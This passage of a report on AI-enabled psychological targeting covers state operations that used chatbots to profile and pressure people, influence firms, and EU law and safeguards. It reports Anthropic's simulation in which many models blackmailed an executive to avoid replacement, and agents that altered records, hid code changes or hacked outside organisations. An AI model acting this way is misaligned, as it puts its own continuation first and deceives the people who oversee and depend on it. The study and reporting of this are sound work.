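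### Surveillance and pressure points

State agencies and their contractors build profiles to decide whom to watch and how to pressure them. Anthropic describes several such operations in its 2026 report.

| Operation | Aim | What Claude did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, a consultant to state intelligence | Monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Wrote software | The system is running, without Claude |
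| China, Uyghurs in Syria | Recruit informants | Profiled candidates, drafted and translated messages | Anthropic reports no recruits |
| China, religious leaders abroad | Compile files on them | Translated sources and drafted files | Anthropic reports no use of the files |
| China, local police and state security | Suppress petitioners and dissidents | Wrote briefings, and guidance naming ten people for "control" | Anthropic reports no action against the ten |
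| Iran, two security units | Identify and track opponents | Wrote software and analysed 155,216 tweets | One unit picked out 39 accounts |

The Malian case is weak evidence of how well AI reads people, because Claude built the system but did not analyse anyone's data. The system uses other models, running on the agency's own computers, to write an intelligence file on any phone number. The consultant had removed the warrant requirement from that part of the software. Anthropic's ban stopped his design work but could not shut down the finished system.

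Of these cases, the operation in Syria came closest to targeting a person's hopes and fears. The operator collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles of people whose situations, rather than traits, might make them vulnerable, such as being short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. While someone short of money may accept a payment, information about these relatives is mainly useful for making threats because the Chinese police can reach them.

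Claude then scored candidates on how approachable they were and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak. During the conversations, it translated the replies and advised the operator. The operator offered people money for information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation.

This case documents both inferences about real people and the use of those inferences to target them. But nobody has checked whether the inferences were correct. A man who complains about money in a group chat, for example, may be joking or speaking for a relative. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted an offer, and it believes, with only low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

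In the operation against religious leaders, each file had to include the person's scandals and a *zhuashou*, or "handle", a Communist Party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. Requiring a weakness for everybody probably encourages a model to supply one even when there is little evidence, much as models return five trait scores for a 100-word email. An official reading the file may not be able to tell a real weakness from a guess.

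The Iranian units entered data into a shared system that recorded each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped write software for this purpose. A programmer can ask for a web page that displays records without saying whose they are.

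Anthropic linked another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold political conversations with his contacts. They also analysed nearly 52,000 messages to build "psychographic dossiers", files on the attitudes and character of dozens of people inside Iran.

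Yet the accounts in this operation sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic does not say how the operators used the dossiers in conversation or how the contacts responded. Posing as someone the contacts trusted may have mattered more than knowing what each of them was like, and it required a profile of only the activist.

### Companies that sell influence

Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, did not have modern language models, but its reputation still shapes what people expect of psychological targeting. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents while investigating the firm. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) wrote that the company and its parent, SCL, had bought large amounts of commercial data, mainly on American voters,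 and combined it with data derived from Facebook that they got from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge.

The companies built their models mainly with "off the shelf" tools, and some of their own staff worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate. The regulator also found that the companies took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party.

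Ordinary tools can make useful predictions, as the regressions on Facebook Likes did. The staff's concerns and the modest accuracy of such regressions in published research are better reasons for doubt than the tools being ordinary. The ICO investigated whether companies had handled data lawfully and did not test whether any advertisement changed a vote.

People on both sides have read more into the ICO's findings than they contain. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) has a misleading title, because the ICO described poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the company had kept trading. Lucas (2020), a former MP, emphasised in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* that the regulator had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Donald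 Trump's 2016 campaign. Lucas is right that this matters, but it is evidence that the campaign used the data, not that the data won votes.

The Chinese company GoLaxy has raised similar fears. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, studied a set of documents from the company and later released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record reports that, according to the researchers, GoLaxy collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to tailor messages to those profiles. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), though there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

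The documents include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other American public figures. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not public at the time, and GoLaxy denied the claims (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson also describe profiles of over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts. They write that GoLaxy's active operations seem to have been confined to the Indo-Pacific, but they see the American profiles as a sign that it may expand.

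Even if the documents are genuine, a profile of a senator doesn't show that anyone sent the senator a tailored message. Lobbyists also keep files on politicians. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) explains that China relies on for-profit firms for much of its censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Such firms have a commercial reason to make their tools sound powerful, as Cambridge Analytica did.

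### Harassment, recruitment and reach

OpenAI says a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics, including targeting their families and their mental health. The user claimed that in one operation, officers spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. OpenAI found news coverage and social media posts that matched this description.

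The user mostly used ChatGPT to polish the reports. It refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the officers had apparently gone ahead without its help. According to the user's reports, the officers used AI models on their own computers for tasks such as monitoring and profiling.

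The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, which OpenAI could not confirm. Public reach was low. One unit reported making over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. But reach is a poor measure of intimidation, because a photograph of one's own gravestone can be frightening even if nobody else sees it.

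OpenAI also caught users, probably in China, who seemed to be trying to recruit Americans as sources. One uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked ChatGPT to personalise an email offering paid consulting work. The user told it to flatter the recipient about their background and make the job sound relaxed and confidential. OpenAI could not tell whether the user had sent the email, and found no evidence of a reply.

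The Reddit experiment compared tailored messages with generic ones, but none of these operators is known to have done so. The closest comparison in OpenAI's report is between the accounts that posted messages. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The tweets also differed in wording, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1.

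### A simulation of blackmail

In all of these cases, a person decided to exploit someone and used AI to help. In 2025, Anthropic used a simulation to test whether AI models would exploit someone on their own initiative. Each model worked for a fictional company and had access to its email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

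Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* covers 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers designed the situation so that the model could reach its goal only through harmful behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

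The test required little skill at reading people, since the emails revealed the affair and most people would guess that a man in that position fears exposure. It is stronger evidence that models can use such a fact, because nobody told them to make a threat. The executive was fictional, so the test can't show whether the threat would have worked.

According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work to train the behaviour away. These results come from a developer testing its own models. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have encountered descriptions of it in training and learned to recognise it.

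A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes other simulations in which AI agents still misbehaved by altering records, hiding a change to a program's code, or coaching a person to act on their behalf.

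## Law and safeguards against psychological targeting

Extortion and romance fraud were crimes long before anyone used AI for them, so new AI rules are unlikely to deter the people who commit them. Rules matter more to lenders, shops, political campaigns and app makers that want to stay in business. Each safeguard acts on a different stage of the process, from data to inference, tailoring and decision.

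| Safeguard | Where it acts | How |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data, inference | Limits what organisations may record or infer about a person |
| EU political advertising regulation | Tailoring | Restricts profiling for online political ads |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Tailoring, decision | Bans manipulation and exploitation likely to cause significant harm |
| New York pricing law | Decision | Tells buyers that a price depends on their data |
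| Developers' tests | Tailoring | Measure how well a model manipulates people |
| Privacy panels in chatbots | Data | Help users remove details before sending them |
| AI labels and warnings | Decision | Tell people who or what is trying to influence them |

### Profiles, political ads and prices

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, even if the inference is wrong. A lender that writes "afraid of eviction" in a customer's file therefore needs a legal basis, and the customer can ask to see the entry. Anyone can also stop an organisation from profiling them for direct marketing, without giving a reason.

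EU data protection law gives stronger protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this protection extends to facts someone could deduce from other information, as when a partner's name reveals a person's sexual orientation. It would probably cover a model's guess that a customer is depressed, but it would not cover a guess that he fears eviction, because money and housing aren't among the protected categories.

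Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only words an offer more persuasively. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who keeps notes on the seller of a house they want to live in.

The EU has had stricter rules for online political ads since October 2025. An advertiser may target people using personal data only if it collected the data from them directly and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on specially protected data is illegal even with consent. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. The experiments on political messages suggest that campaigns lose little persuasive power under such rules, because they can still send all voters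 the same fact-filled argument.

New York's rule on personalised prices took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from retailers. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice is the same whether the customer gets a discount or pays extra, so it doesn't help anyone spot a bad deal. It could still lower prices if enough buyers walked away when they saw it, as in the ticket example.

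### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The manipulation ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

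The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts, explain how the Commission reads these terms. One example of manipulation in the guidelines is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages that lead them into significant harm. The Commission also includes manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a system learns to manipulate people because doing so earns a reward in training, as the simulated therapist did when it learned to encourage gullible users' harmful urges.

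The usual test in consumer law is how a practice would affect an average person. That test works badly for a message tailored to one reader, who may be unusually easy to frighten. The Commission therefore lets regulators consider the effect on the person targeted when manipulation is personalised.

The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, unless the use is criminal. A home buyer could have a chatbot play on a seller's fears without breaking either ban, but an estate agent who did so for a client would not be exempt. The Act also excludes uses for national security, which would exempt much intelligence work.

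The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In May 2026, member states were still choosing the national authorities that would enforce them. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that most member states consulted saw no need to change the list. But the main consultation took place in May 2025, before any authority had enforced the bans.

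Early enforcement has concerned other matters, and no case under either manipulation ban seems to have become public by October 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, about model safety and the copyright status of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

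### A lender that learns of an eviction

Suppose a man asks a lender's chatbot for €3,000, to be repaid with interest after a year, and mentions that he is afraid of being evicted. People with his credit record normally pay 18%. The chatbot has learned that customers who fear eviction seldom refuse an offer, so it quotes him 32%, reminds him twice of what he could lose, and says the offer ends at midnight. He accepts and pays €420 more in interest than he would have at the usual rate.

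The AI Act applies because the lender is using the chatbot for business. It is less clear whether the chatbot is manipulating the man. If the midnight deadline is false, the chatbot is deceiving him. If everything it tells him is true, the lender can argue that this is lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is transparent and accurate. But the Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly detects consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Secretly raising the man's price in response to his fear looks very similar.

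The regulator must also link the pressure to his decision. A man who needs money to keep his home might accept a loan at 32% from anyone, with or without reminders. The best evidence would be the lender's records, if some customers in his position got the same offer without the pressure. However, the Commission doesn't require proof that the technique worked on him, only that it was likely to distort his decision or that the lender designed it to.

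The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may be easier to apply, because the regulator wouldn't have to show that the chatbot impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The Commission also gives a similar example of a system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in dire financial trouble.

But this ban covers a frightened tenant only if his vulnerability comes from a specific social or economic situation. The Commission thinks over-indebtedness may count, even if it is temporary, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A tenant deep in debt would therefore probably qualify. One with a good salary whose landlord wants the flat for his daughter may be just as frightened, but he would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban.

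Both bans require significant harm, and €420 may or may not be enough. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the extra interest puts the man further behind on his rent and he loses his home, the harm is clearly significant. If he repays the loan without much trouble, the regulator might point to the scale of the practice instead, since 50,000 such loans would cost borrowers €21 million.

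The lender would probably reply that it charges a higher rate because someone facing eviction is more likely to default, not because the applicant is afraid. A regulator could test this by sending the chatbot pairs of applications that give the same financial facts, including the threatened eviction, and differ only in how frightened the applicant sounds. If the chatbot quoted higher rates to the applicants who sounded more frightened, credit risk would be a poor explanation for the difference.

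A breach therefore seems likely if the deadline is false, the man is deep in debt and the loan makes his situation much worse. A breach is doubtful if the chatbot's statements are true and he can afford the interest. Even then, the lender may have broken EU consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

### What developers test for

A lender usually builds its chatbot on another company's model, so that company can check the model for manipulative abilities before the lender uses it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most capable models. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

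Google DeepMind tests separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. In experiments it published in 2026, with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, how often a model used these tactics did not reliably predict how much the tactics influenced people. Similarly, in a shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving a manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics produced no measurable advantage. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for testing its effect on people.

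OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, but the April 2025 version dropped it. The framework now tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that they could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced the reports on romance scams and influence campaigns.

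OpenAI's approach can catch an operator who is already manipulating people, while testing before release can show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. A company can use both, and the large persuasion experiments show that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is. But the lender's €21 million is far below OpenAI's threshold and probably below Google DeepMind's too, so neither framework is designed to prevent ordinary commercial exploitation.

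The EU now requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of large-scale harm from manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Labels, warnings and privacy panels

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are machines. The research on AI callers selling loan renewals found that a label like this can have a large effect. That research predates today's chatbots, and people may since have become used to dealing with machines. The label puts people off honest offers as well as dishonest ones, and it doesn't show them whether the chatbot has a profile of them.

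Telling people that they are being targeted has protected them less. Matched political ads were still more persuasive than unmatched ones after a warning, and telling people that a chatbot was using their heart rate didn't clearly reduce how much their opinions changed.

Another approach is to help people reveal less about themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for office tasks, such as searching a contract or drafting an email. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing names, addresses, dates of birth or other identifying details. The panel let the student delete each detail, replace it with a fake one or make it vaguer.

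Without the panel, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the chatbot's privacy settings. With the panel, nine students tried to send most or all of their material. Three of them removed every flagged detail, five removed some and one removed none. Five students used at least one of the privacy settings, which the panel had made easier to find.

The panel clearly got students to act, since its buttons weren't available before. But everyone had the panel in the second session, so practice may have contributed to other changes, such as students deleting details by hand before sending a message. The details were also invented, and people may treat their own differently.

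The students seldom protected anything the panel had missed. The panel left out health and financial details by design, and only one student looked for them. Four others noticed such details or suspected there were more, but did nothing about them. A panel may therefore lead users to assume wrongly that it covers everything.

The larger problem is that a manipulator needs other information more than identifying details. If the man deletes his name, which the lender already knows, the chatbot still learns that he fears eviction. He could delete any mention of that fear instead, but it may be why he is asking for help. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues found that students tended to share whatever they thought the chatbot needed for the task. Rewriting a question in less personal terms, as Dash and colleagues tried, helps only when the answer doesn't depend on the person's circumstances.

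The man could also send an AI agent to negotiate for him, with instructions not to mention the eviction. A capable agent might get him a better rate, but the lender's chatbot might trick it into revealing the eviction, as one agent did to its opponents in the negotiation competition. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people bargaining with a seller or lender that profiles them do better with their own agent than without one.

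### Personalisation that helps

A chatbot that infers that a customer fears eviction could tell him about emergency rent support, suggest a longer repayment period or advise him not to borrow. A law that banned AI from inferring people's fears would prevent this help as well as the exploitation of those fears.

Supporters of a broad ban can answer that the customer mentioned the eviction himself, so the chatbot had nothing to infer. That answer covers only people who say what is wrong. Someone thinking about suicide may only hint at it, and a chatbot barred from inferring anything from the hint couldn't direct them to help.

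The AI Act deals with this objection by banning only manipulation and exploitation that are likely to cause significant harm. The Commission says that banks may consider a client's age or financial situation to protect and support vulnerable people, provided they comply with other laws. It also accepts a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and quitting improves their health. People who think manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning would still object to that chatbot. The harm requirement also makes the bans hard to enforce, as the lender's case illustrates.

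A narrower rule could bar lenders from using chatbot conversations to set interest rates. The lender's chatbot could still use what the man said about his eviction to suggest rent support, but the program that set his interest rate would receive only the financial facts he had entered in his application. Regulators could check compliance with the same paired applications, without having to prove that anyone suffered significant harm. The rule wouldn't stop the chatbot from using his fear to sell him a loan he didn't need.
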